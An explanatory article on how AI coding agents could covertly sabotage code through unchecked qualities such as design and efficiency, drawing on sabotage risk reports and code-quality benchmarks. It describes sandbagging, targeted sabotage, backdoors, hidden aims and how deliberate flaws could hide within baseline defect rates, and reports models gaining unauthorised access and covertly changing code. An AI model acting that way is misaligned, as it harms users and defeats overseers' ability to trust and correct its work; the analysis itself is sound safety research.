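# Covert sabotage by AI coding agents through code qualities that tests cannot check

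## Which qualities of code can no automated check express?

Covert sabotage by an AI coding agent is deliberate harm that the agent does through the software it writes, while its work looks ordinary. A coding agent is an AI model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little human input. People cannot read everything such agents produce, so they rely on automated checks, such as tests, type checkers, style checkers and security scanners, to accept or reject code. These checks can show that a program gives the right answers on chosen inputs. They give much weaker evidence, and sometimes none, about whether the program is well designed, whether it will stay fast as the data grows, and whether people can change it later without breaking it. An unchecked quality is an important property of code that no automated check in use measures. The worry is that an agent could sabotage code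 by damaging these qualities.

Agents now write enough code for this to matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic sells Claude and is not a typical software company, but its procedures give a fair idea of what heavy delegation looks like.

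### From request to merged code

After a developer describes a task, the agent reads the existing code, edits it, runs it, and opens a pull request, which is a set of changes proposed for the main codebase. The project's maintainers then review the pull request and either merge it or close it, as *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) describes. Under continuous integration, automated checks run every time someone pushes a change. The usual checks are static analysis (examining code without running it), tests, and a trial build of the whole program, according to *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026). All of them should pass before the merge.

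In code review, someone other than the author reads a change and comments on it, asks for revisions or approves it. Review is the natural place to judge a design, but it often doesn't happen. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in fairly popular projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% were reviewed only by other AI systems, so a person helped review roughly 16% of the total.

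Human-written code got little human review too. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 71% of the AI-written ones and 65% of the human-written ones got a review, and a person took part for about 30% of each, by Duma and colleagues' counts. But in those projects, about a quarter of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an agent ("fix this", "run that"), against under 2% on human-written ones. The researchers' "human review" category also includes remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so these figures overstate how much people read the code.

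According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let the company's AI reviewer give an approval that counts toward the number a project requires. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen parts of the codebase. Anthropic has gone further with its own code. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, describes several narrowly focused review agents reading each pull request, with human review reserved for regulated or truly critical code. People also check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted toward risky ones. Clinton names the threats behind this design: a hijacked agent that introduces a malicious change, poisoned outside components, and a larger number of familiar security holes. The list doesn't include slow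 or tangled code, which is sensible for a security team but leaves those qualities to any other reviewers.

### What "quality" covers

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010:2023 gives software engineers an agreed vocabulary for product quality, which it divides into nine characteristics, each with several parts. India adopted the standard unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024). The January 2026 draft of a companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), gives formulas for measuring the characteristics. These formulas make it possible to sort the nine roughly by how well a machine can check them before a merge, though neither document does so.

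| What a check can do before the merge | Characteristics | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Measure it well, given a stated requirement | Functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, most of flexibility | Run the program and compare the result with the requirement |
| Measure a stand-in | Security, reliability, safety | Share of break-in attempts that failed; faults found so far; share of listed hazards that the product handled |
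| Leave most of it to judgement | Maintainability, much of interaction capability (how well people can use the product) | Complexity scores, user trials, experienced opinion |

There is no sharp line between the qualities an automated check can express and those it can't. Functional suitability includes whether the functions fit the user's task, which is partly a matter of opinion, and a scanner can settle some narrow security questions. Efficiency, design, and resistance to future breakage still show the range well enough for this argument.

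Under the standard, performance efficiency means working "within specified time and throughput parameters". An automated check can time a program, but if nobody specified those parameters, it can't fail the program for being inefficient.

Design is part of maintainability, which is how easily and safely people can understand, change and extend code. One task in *Needle in the Repo*, a maintainability benchmark (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), was to extend an addition function to more types of number over three steps. In 17 of the 23 set-ups tested, the AI wrote a separate, nearly identical definition for each type, although a single general definition would have covered them all. Both versions add correctly and pass every test, but supporting a fifth type would require another definition in the copied version and no change in the general one.

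The usual proxy measures don't capture this. One measure in the ISO/IEC draft is the share of modules with acceptable cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of separate paths through a piece of code. Each project sets its own threshold for "acceptable". Both addition functions get the best possible score because neither contains a branch. Analysability, another part of maintainability, is how easily a maintainer can find the cause of a failure or work out what a change will affect. The draft measures it by counting logged operations and diagnostic functions, but a program could score well on both and still be very hard to read.

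The standard defines modifiability as people being able to change the product "without introducing defects or degrading existing product quality". For example, a program with the same tax rate written in three places can pass every test today, but someone can introduce a defect next year by updating only two of them. The draft offers two measures of modifiability: the time that changes took compared with the expected time, and the share of changes that people finished on schedule without causing an incident. Both measures are reasonable, but nobody can compute them on the day of the merge because the changes haven't happened yet.

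Engineers call the accumulated effect of such choices technical debt. Someone saves work at the start, which makes later changes slower and riskier for others. Those others are seldom the users. The Bureau of Indian Standards text includes a table showing whom each of nine characteristics affects, and maintainability is the only one with no mark against primary users. It affects only those who maintain the system. A customer can complain about a slow page or a wrong total, but cannot tell that the code behind a correct total has become hard to change.

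Anthropic's own account of its code has the same gap. It defines "good code" as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Anthropic tracks whether the code works through a success rate, judged by another Claude model, that it compares across models. On whether engineers can build on the code, it reports what its staff believe and notes that they don't fully agree.

### A passing test and an 83-minute wait

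A program can pass its test and still be unusable in practice. For example, a developer might remove duplicates from a list by comparing every pair of entries. A list of n entries has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a list of 100 requires 4,950 comparisons. A machine that does 100 million comparisons a second finishes them in about 50 millionths of a second. When the developer tests the function on a list of this size, the output is correct and the test passes.

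If someone then runs it on a million entries with few repeats, it must compare nearly all of the roughly 500 billion pairs, which takes the same machine about 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes. The work has grown by a factor of about a hundred million, though the list is only ten thousand times longer. The standard remedy is to keep a record of the entries already seen and look up each new one in it, which takes about a million lookups and finishes almost instantly.

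This is an honest mistake. The developer was probably thinking of a mailing list with a few hundred names, where comparing every pair is fine. A somewhat bigger test might not have exposed the problem, because the slow version takes only half a second on 10,000 entries, which few people would question. At 100,000 entries it takes 50 seconds, which somebody would notice. It is easy to write a check that runs the function on a million entries and fails it if it takes more than a few seconds. But somebody first has to decide that the program must handle a million entries, and write that down.

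### Why the gap exists

The list example reflects a general limit of testing, which is that a test suite tries only some of the possible inputs, usually because there are too many to try them all. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) therefore wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that this is not strictly true, and that Dijkstra knew it. When a function has finitely many possible inputs, someone can in principle try them all. A function of one 32-bit whole number has about 4.3 billion inputs, which would take about four seconds to test at a billion tests a second. At the same rate, a function of two 64-bit numbers would take around 10²² years. A column in Communications of the ACM treats Dijkstra's remark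 as an excellent advertisement for testing, because finding bugs is useful, but insists that finding bugs is different from verifying a program.

Tests also have to run the new code, and often they don't. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran the test suites of projects that had merged pull requests from coding agents. Pre-existing tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. For nearly two thirds of the Python pull requests, they executed none of the changed lines. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from such a pass about how the new code behaves. Dipongkor and colleagues also count such untested code as technical debt, because its problems can go unnoticed until something fails in use.

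A test runs the code and then checks whether the output is correct. Testers call the part that decides this the oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the research, uses a function that reports whether a year is a leap year to explain why this is difficult. Given 1900, the function correctly returns "no", because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. But a test can confirm this only if someone has supplied the rule or the answer. A calendar provides the answer for leap years, but most software has no such reference. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) observes that developers rarely have a full specification of what their program should do, so they fall back on handwritten test cases or on partial oracles, such as comparing two programs that ought to agree.

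There may be no single correct behaviour for a test to check. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the usual assumption of a single true oracle unreasonable, since different engineers or users may expect different behaviour. For practical purposes, it treats the pull request's author as "the person (or machine)" who decides whether a test result is acceptable. This convention is workable among colleagues, but when the author is a coding agent, the agent both writes the code and decides what counts as correct.

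Oracles are also code, so they can have bugs. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system written entirely by AI, and 12 of the project's recorded defects were in the oracles. One test had no expected result on file, so the test runner skipped it without reporting it. Some oracles could not fail, and no other oracle exposed them. The agent found two of these only because it noticed an error message directly above a success message. *TinyMonOS* ranks a false pass as the most dangerous result an oracle can produce, because the agent trusts it and moves on.

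Tools that examine a program's code instead of testing it on sample inputs also have limits. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others lack it. For example, suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program sorts every list correctly. Given any program M and input x, we could write a new program that runs M on x, discards the result, and then sorts its list correctly. The new program would sort every list correctly exactly when M stops on x. The checker could therefore be used to decide whether any program stops on any input, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

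The theorem rules out only a single procedure that is right about every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, or build tools that sometimes return "don't know" or reject a good program to be safe. The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of the program's text, such as how many times a definition appears in a file.

More importantly, Rice's theorem doesn't cover design. The two addition functions compute the same sums, so they share every property the theorem is about, and even a test of every possible pair of numbers couldn't tell them apart. They differ in how much work the next change will take, which depends on what that change is. An engineer could defend the copied version because it is short, anyone can read it, and the repetition adds no work if nobody ever asks for a fifth type of number. Zhu and colleagues wrote an automated check that rejects the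 copied version by looking for one general definition and for repeated ones. They could do this because they had built the exercise themselves and had already decided which future change the code should prepare for. They caution that such text-matching signals work only in the case they were made for and should not be used alone to judge maintainability.

### What more money could fix

Some of these limits will remain however good the tools become. No checker will be right about all programs, a finite set of tests will always leave most of a very large input range untried, and nobody will be able to list every change that people will want in five years. Users may also disagree about what a program should do, which is not a technical problem.

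Many of the other gaps in automated checking remain because closing them takes effort. Teams could write the test with a million entries, extend the tests to the lines they now miss, write down the specification, or prove a critical component correct. If this work became easier, automated checks could cover more. None of these methods is enough alone, which is why a University of Washington course (2014) teaches testing alongside static analysis, proofs and code review. The course also quotes Donald Knuth's 1977 warning about a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

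By this standard, automated checks can mostly capture efficiency, given enough resources and a specified load. They can only partly capture design and resistance to future breakage. A team can write checks for the changes it foresees, but for the rest it still depends on the judgement of the code's author and reviewers.

### Mistakes and sabotage

An AI model is misaligned when it acts on aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It is scheming when it pursues such aims and deliberately hides them from the people overseeing it. Sabotage is deliberately damaging work or systems that people trusted the AI with. These terms overlap but are not equivalent, because a misaligned model might not try to hide its aims and might never damage anything.

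Sabotage requires intent to harm, so an honest mistake doesn't count, however much damage it does. Two agents could write identical functions that compare every pair of entries in a list, one by mistake and the other as sabotage. The first might compare every pair because the example in its instructions was a short list. The second might know that the list will reach a million entries and that a faster method exists, and choose the slow one to hurt the user.

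A reviewer who has only the code therefore cannot tell which of these happened. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from what the agent wrote while working or how it behaves when the stakes change. Reviewers can also count flaws across many pull requests. Honest work contains every common flaw at some rate, called the baseline defect rate, so one more slow function among thousands of pull requests proves nothing about intent. A rate clearly above the baseline would be worth explaining, though a model that is worse at programming would also exceed it.

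## Why might a misaligned AI write poor code on purpose, and what harm could follow?

Writing poor code on purpose would be risky for a misaligned AI, because people who noticed might retrain it or stop using it. It would need something to gain and a fair chance of getting away with it. The argument that it could have both rests on five premises:

1. The AI has an aim that its developers did not intend, and it hides that aim.
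2. Some of its work threatens the aim or could serve it.
3. That work has important qualities that no automated check measures.
4. Poor quality of that kind looks like ordinary error.
5. The damage adds up to something serious before anyone corrects it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) analyzes in detail the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. It builds on *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, which singled out sabotage because, unlike hallucination (an AI's confident invention of facts), it could be hard to respond to without a lot of preparation. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe very low in February and raised its estimate to low in August, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

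### Three kinds of sabotage

Anthropic describes eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Three of them mainly involve the research and code that the model produces. The company compares the pathways by how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single act would be (complexity).

| Pathway | What the AI would do | Frequency | Complexity |
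|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Underperform on many pieces of safety research, each of which looks ordinary | High | Low |
| Targeted sabotage | Take a few well-chosen harmful actions, each clearly wrong if someone looks at it | Low | High |
| Code backdoors | Plant security weaknesses that later AI models can find easily and people are unlikely to notice | Low | High |

Sandbagging means deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's examples of diffuse sandbagging are "writing buggy code", "writing needlessly inefficient code", reporting fake data, taking too long over experiments, pursuing unpromising ideas, and giving false conclusions on questions where people tend to accept the model's judgement. None of this requires much skill. The outward sign would be more frequent lapses than people would expect from the model's general ability.

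Badly designed code, which is hard to change, isn't on that list, though the list is only illustrative. Poor design seems a weak way to sabotage research, because researchers often write a script for one experiment and never extend it. It would do more damage in the shared tools that a research team builds on for years.

Targeted sabotage could mean putting a very damaging bug into an important system, or tampering with a few experiments so that they give the opposite result. This is difficult mostly because the model would have to recognise where the damage would matter most and where nobody was likely to catch it. It would also have to carry out the sabotage well.

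An AI could leave a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, for a later misaligned model to use. Anthropic considers this harder than it might sound. Large systems already contain undiscovered security weaknesses, so a planted one would add little if the later model is far better than people at finding them. If the model is only slightly better, the planted weakness has to be easy for it to spot but hard for people, which would take considerable skill or many attempts.

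### Where a hidden aim could come from

Training might give an AI a bad aim by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The main way Anthropic could foresee a dangerous and consistent aim emerging in the near future was for reward hacking to generalise into wider misbehaviour, but it did not consider this a major risk for Opus 4.6.

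Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and lists several other possible origins of misalignment. Training examples that each look harmless could together teach something bad. A model that already has a bad aim might also deliberately behave well during training to keep that aim from being corrected. This last possibility fits the first premise best and is the hardest to test, because a model that succeeded would look like a well-behaved one.

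There is little evidence that such aims arise easily. Anthropic's researchers have deliberately tried to create misaligned models to study them. One model learned to misbehave, but so inconsistently that Anthropic describes it as having a general tendency towards bad behaviour and no particular goal. In another experiment, the researchers used heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden objective, and it readily confessed to the objective until they trained it intensively not to. Both results suggest that a small mistake in training is unlikely to produce a capable schemer. But these models were weaker than current ones, and Anthropic acknowledged in April that this significantly limited its confidence that the findings would hold for Mythos Preview.

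Real incidents also leave open whether a model would write poor code on purpose. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This is misaligned behaviour, but a model that is too eager to finish its task has no obvious reason to do the task badly. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe staged simulations in which models covertly changed code. Current models can therefore hide a change, but the simulations don't establish whether any model has a lasting aim that would lead it to do so in ordinary work.

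### Does the aim have to last?

Probably the best objection to the threat of diffuse sandbagging is that it requires a persistent aim, because a model would have to underperform in many separate sessions, for different people and on different tasks. A model that turns hostile only in a few strange conversations could not do this, although it might commit a single act of targeted sabotage if an opportunity arose in one of them. Anthropic argues that the more often a pathway to harm requires misbehaviour in independent settings, the more its testers should expect to see a consistent dangerous aim, and they found none in Opus 4.6.

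Copies of a model could all underperform on safety research without conspiring. They come out of the same training, so if an aversion to safety research arose there, every copy would have it from the start. Anthropic expects that a complicated plan would have trouble spreading unnoticed from one session to another, because it would have to pass through messages and code that people or monitors read. That is a good reason to doubt elaborate plots, but underperformance is simple enough that the copies would have nothing to coordinate.

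Anthropic finds it easier to rule out misalignment that shows up across a broad range of settings than misalignment that depends on a particular context. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the context might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. The misalignment would then be rare in tests but common in real work, where diffuse sandbagging would take place.

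This objection therefore depends on how good the tests are and how well a model can hide its behavior from them. In February, Anthropic counted the lack of any tendency to sandbag as strong reassurance about this pathway, but in April, for Mythos Preview, it called that reassurance only moderate.

### What there would be to gain

Safety researchers try to find out whether AI models are misaligned and build safeguards in case they are. A misaligned model would benefit if this research failed, because good research could expose the model's aim or lead people to take away its access. Anthropic describes sandbagging as a model performing poorly on tasks "where good performance could lead to its future disempowerment".

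One possible harm is delay. Anthropic estimated in February that selective sandbagging was unlikely to make a given experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long, because people took part in every critical stage of the research. But if a safeguard took four months instead of one, and more capable models kept arriving on schedule, the company would run those models for an extra three months without it.

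False research results could be worse than late ones. A model might slightly misrepresent one finding after another until the company trusted a safeguard that didn't work. The company would then see no reason to hold back a release, as it could if it knew the research was late. Anthropic considers the case where the model later exploits the faulty safeguard.

The other target is critical systems, such as those that protect a company's AI models or monitor what they do. Weak code there could help a misaligned model, perhaps a later one, escape control. Anthropic stresses that each of its pathways would make a later catastrophe more likely but would not be a catastrophe in itself.

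Anthropic's analysis concentrates on AI developers because models tend to get their most powerful access there first, large amounts of computing power are within reach, and sabotage could do most to change the course of AI development. Anthropic also considers other AI companies and major governments. Its main concern in government is a model that shapes the information reaching decision-makers, which has little to do with code.

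A misaligned AI would have little to gain from sabotaging most business software. If an agent writes a slow stock-tracking program for a furniture shop, the staff wait longer for their reports, but the agent gains no access or influence and is no safer from retraining. An annoyed customer might also investigate the problem. A strategic AI would do better to write good code for the shop and protect its own reputation.

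There are some exceptions. Code written for an ordinary product can end up in a critical one, particularly if it is in a library that many companies share. An AI might also object to its customer. In tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that sabotage on moral grounds was extremely rare but did occur. And a model that tends to misbehave in general, like the inconsistent one in Anthropic's experiment, might write bad code anywhere because it isn't following a strategy.

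A business can't learn much about these cases from Anthropic's analysis, which prioritizes sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. Sabotage of a furniture shop's software falls below that threshold, so the analysis doesn't address whether such software is safe.

### What training rewards

Many qualities of safety research go unchecked. Researchers run an experiment because they don't know the answer, so they can't compare the result with a reference, as they could with a leap-year function. Code for early-stage research also gets less scrutiny than security-relevant code, which Anthropic reviews much more consistently.

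Even so, training gives some protection. If a model in reinforcement learning must write a program that passes a set of tests and deliberately writes one that fails, it gets a low score, and training makes that behaviour less likely. After this has happened across a wide range of programming tasks, a tendency to hold back should be hard to sustain. Anthropic makes this argument for programming and machine-learning tasks and for "similar checkable tasks". It thinks the effect probably carries over in part to safety research that relies on experiments, and it points out that successive models have improved similarly on its safety-related tests and its general capability tests. A model that was holding back only on safety would probably improve more slowly on the safety-related tests.

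Anthropic considers this weak reassurance, partly because it did not train models directly to do well on safety-specific tasks. A model might also perform well whenever it expects to be scored but hold back in real work. The similar progress on tests would not reveal that, because a model would expect tests to be scored.

The argument is even weaker for qualities that tests don't check. The general and copied addition functions in *Needle in the Repo* pass the same tests, so if the score depends only on those tests, training does not favour the better design. Nor does it favour a fast function over a slow one if the test data is small enough. A human or AI judge could score these qualities, and Anthropic did use AI judges for part of Opus 4.6's training on ordinary tasks. How much this helps depends on what the judges look for and whether they can recognise it.

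Training that doesn't reward good design is likely to make a model careless rather than teach it to sabotage code, because the model learns to do well on what is scored and neglects the rest. This carelessness matters here mainly because it raises the baseline defect rate, which makes a few deliberate flaws harder to pick out.

### Poor work that looks honest

Anthropic concedes that the results of diffuse, low-level sandbagging may look like innocent errors. Reviewers can sometimes detect intent in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Anthropic thinks a model that sandbagged regularly would probably mention it often enough for someone to notice. But a model may not need written reasoning to do a simple task slightly badly on purpose, so there may be no written evidence of its intent.

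Research areas differ so much in difficulty and tools that it is hard to compare a model's safety work with its other work. A model that programs well in general but poorly on safety projects would look suspicious, but because of these differences Anthropic was not confident that it could detect sandbagging from unusually bad performance in one area.

Targeted sabotage, by contrast, relies on nobody looking, because the harmful act would be fairly clearly wrong to anyone who saw it. That is risky at a company that watches its models closely, since Anthropic says a handful of unambiguous attempts could lead it to remove a model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more. It would be less risky in the many open-source projects where no person reviews most AI-written pull requests, but a misaligned AI usually has much less to gain there.

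Backdoors also depend on disguise, but security teams already look for such flaws and rarely give slow code the same scrutiny.

### How the damage adds up

Small flaws do little harm unless there are many of them, but having many makes a pattern easier to detect. Suppose that 10% of honest code changes contain some needless inefficiency, and that a sandbagging model raises this to 12%. Among 100 changes, the expected number of inefficient ones rises from 10 to 12, which is within the usual variation of about 3 either way. Among 10,000 changes, it rises from 1,000 to 1,200, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance because the usual variation is only about 30.

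This calculation assumes that someone is counting and knows the honest rate is 10%. They could learn that rate only from honest work of similar difficulty, and the differences between research areas make such work hard to find. A new model might also exceed the rate because it is a weaker programmer.

People may notice serious harm without any statistics. Anthropic argues that rare and minor sandbagging could escape its tests but would do little harm, while frequent and severe sandbagging would be obvious to researchers who pay close attention to the quality of Claude's work. This seems right for projects that somebody cares about. In April, Anthropic limited its estimate of a fourfold delay to projects that are at least one employee's main priority, and it expected even these projects to become less protected as models became more reliable and people trusted them more.

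A single false result might be enough for targeted sabotage to cause harm, so it doesn't need to accumulate. The defence is to avoid depending on any one result, and Anthropic tries to test its findings in more ways as it relies on them more. It expects that it could reverse most of the harm if it caught the sabotage reasonably quickly. It also doesn't have to catch every attempt, because finding one would prompt a search for the rest.

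By August, Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026) treated diffuse sandbagging separately from other reversible threats, and argued that catastrophic harm from it was "likely to be mitigated" unless the misalignment was both unknown and widespread. Mowshowitz agrees that conscious sandbagging would probably be discovered eventually, and doubts that the effects are serious yet. But he expects people to be worse at catching a model that underperforms because it lacks motivation, and thinks this already happens to some extent. Such underperformance wouldn't be sabotage, but a safety project that depended on the model's work could lose just as much time.

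## How good is AI-written code on the qualities that tests miss?

Honest AI-written code has no single baseline defect rate. Published rates for AI-written code range from about 3% to about 50%, depending on which flaws researchers count, what kind of work they examine and how they look for flaws. Much of the evidence comes from 2024 and 2025 models, which newer models have surpassed. The researchers who collected it treated the flaws as ordinary weaknesses and did not check whether any were intentional.

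### Would the maintainers merge it?

Reviews by a project's maintainers can measure what tests miss in AI-written code. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR didn't tell them which changes came from an AI. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source projects that grades each attempt by running tests. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

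The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

The 68% figure is as useful as the headline result because it means that experienced maintainers objected to about one in three human changes that their own projects had accepted. Most of these objections were probably minor, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable. Still, reviewers often object to honest work, whoever wrote it.

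Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality and others for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem, which are functional errors that the tests missed. The share of acceptable changes barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many attempts that would have failed the tests with the earlier model now failed only on quality.

METR gave the agents one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems and does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions.

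*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports newer measurements from a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse any change that failed them. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other solution's score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Tests check most behaviour, and an AI judge grades readability and design.

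In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical today because both methods print to the same place. But if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

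Opus 4.8 led the first version of the benchmark in June 2026, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria, and reported newer models' scores on both the new and previous versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
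| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

All six models scored within 8 points of each other on version 1.1, but their scores spread over nearly 22 points on version 2.0. Agents that look alike under a moderately demanding standard can therefore differ more under a stricter one.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that these scores are not acceptance rates, which Cognition reports separately. Since no solution can score more than 100%, a model that averages 45.5% must have passed every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably in more. The blockers include correctness, so a failure may be an ordinary bug. The scores compare models only with one another, so they don't show how an ordinary human contributor would do.

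### Does the structure hold up?

*Needle in the Repo*, the benchmark with the two addition functions, comes closer to measuring design on its own. Each of its 21 C++ exercises has tests for behaviour and a separate check for structure. Zhu and colleagues ran it on 23 set-ups of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models from 2025 and early 2026. The average set-up solved 36.2% of the exercises. The best two, which used GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 as agents, each solved 57.1%, or 12 of the 21.

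Those figures make the designs sound worse than they were, because many of the attempts didn't work. Of 483 attempts, 175 passed both the tests and the structural check, and 64 passed the tests but failed the structural check. About 27% of the working solutions therefore had a structural flaw. This is probably the nearest thing to a baseline rate for poor design, but it would be a mistake to apply it to everyday code, because Zhu and colleagues chose exercises in which a poor shortcut is tempting. Only three of those exercises, including the addition function, account for 48 of the 64 flawed solutions.

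The set-ups passed 53.5% of the exercises that involved a single change, but 20.6% of those that involved a series of changes, where an early decision affects everything after it. They did best at keeping clear which part of a program controls a piece of changing data (58.7%) and worst at keeping parts of a program from depending on each other unnecessarily (2 of 46 attempts succeeded). The percentages for individual skills are rough because each skill had only two or three exercises.

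Real agents run code constantly, but Zhu and colleagues didn't let theirs run any, so some of the failures result from that restriction. They also didn't test human programmers, who might well copy the addition function too if they were in a hurry.

Good design often means using what a project already provides. The team behind the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026) counts how often a model uses the framework's own functions without a hint. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 26 of 63 runs (41%), while earlier models ranged from 8% to 35%. It wrote its own substitute in 8 runs, compared with 14 for Claude Opus 5. The Rails team points out that a homemade substitute may pass the checks, but it also leaves the project with a second piece of code to maintain.

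### What the next agent inherits

A more direct test of maintainability is to have someone change the code later and see whether they succeed. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a framework called CodeThread to do this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They started with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. For each task, they deleted the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the rewrites that passed the project's existing tests and didn't already solve the task. An agent then attempted the original task twice, once on the rewritten code and once on the human original.

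The four models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the model solved fewer tasks on agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of long, multi-file changes. The effect varied a lot between models. On the 406 tasks that Patel and colleagues sorted by type, GLM 4.7 solved 39 fewer on agent code, Claude and MiniMax each solved 25 fewer, and GPT-5 solved the same number on both. Each model tried each task only once per version, so part of this variation is luck.

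Patel and colleagues took 405 cases in which a model had succeeded on either the human version of the code or the agent's rewrite but failed on the other, and looked for features that predicted which version it succeeded on. The odds that it was the human version were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92) when the agent had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors. The length and complexity of the inherited code predicted almost nothing.

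For example, a human-written function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version silently continues with a blank. Both versions pass if no test leaves the value out, but a later task may depend on that error. An AI judge traced only about a fifth of the failures on agent code to such changes, and Patel and colleagues have not identified the cause of most of the rest.

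A newer and larger experiment had more favourable results. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent made the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own, with the same task, model and hidden tests. Five coding systems and two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 pairs to compare.

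Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work (confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). When a solution also had to keep every earlier feature working, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. Most of this damage came from ordinary bugs. In 68% of cases, the agent's own previous code already failed a test for an earlier change. The agent almost never repaired it, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. The agent had never seen these tests, and in a project without them, the faulty code could have entered the codebase unnoticed.

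The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests. Pan and colleagues excluded a few tasks that the earlier work had already solved, leaving 619 pairs. Agents succeeded in 57.0% of these when building on their own code and 54.3% when building on the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents leave behind failing tests more than they leave behind code that is hard to maintain.

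That conclusion is probably right for this experiment, but it is stated a little too confidently. In the 57.0% and 54.3% figures, an attempt counts as a success only if all the earlier tests still pass. For the new task alone, the confidence interval runs from a 3.8-point disadvantage to a 1.6-point advantage, so a small disadvantage remains possible. The 619 pairs also come from sequences in which the agent had done well so far, which were probably the easier ones. Two or three small changes may be too few for poor design to matter, and half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of code.

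The two experiments seem to conflict, because the agent code in CodeThread had also passed the existing tests. Different models and tasks may explain this. But in both, the clearest harm came from behaviour that no test had checked when the agent finished its work, while the usual measures of tangled code predicted little. If that holds up, the most harmful unintentional flaw in agent code is more often a function with slightly unexpected behaviour than an ugly design.

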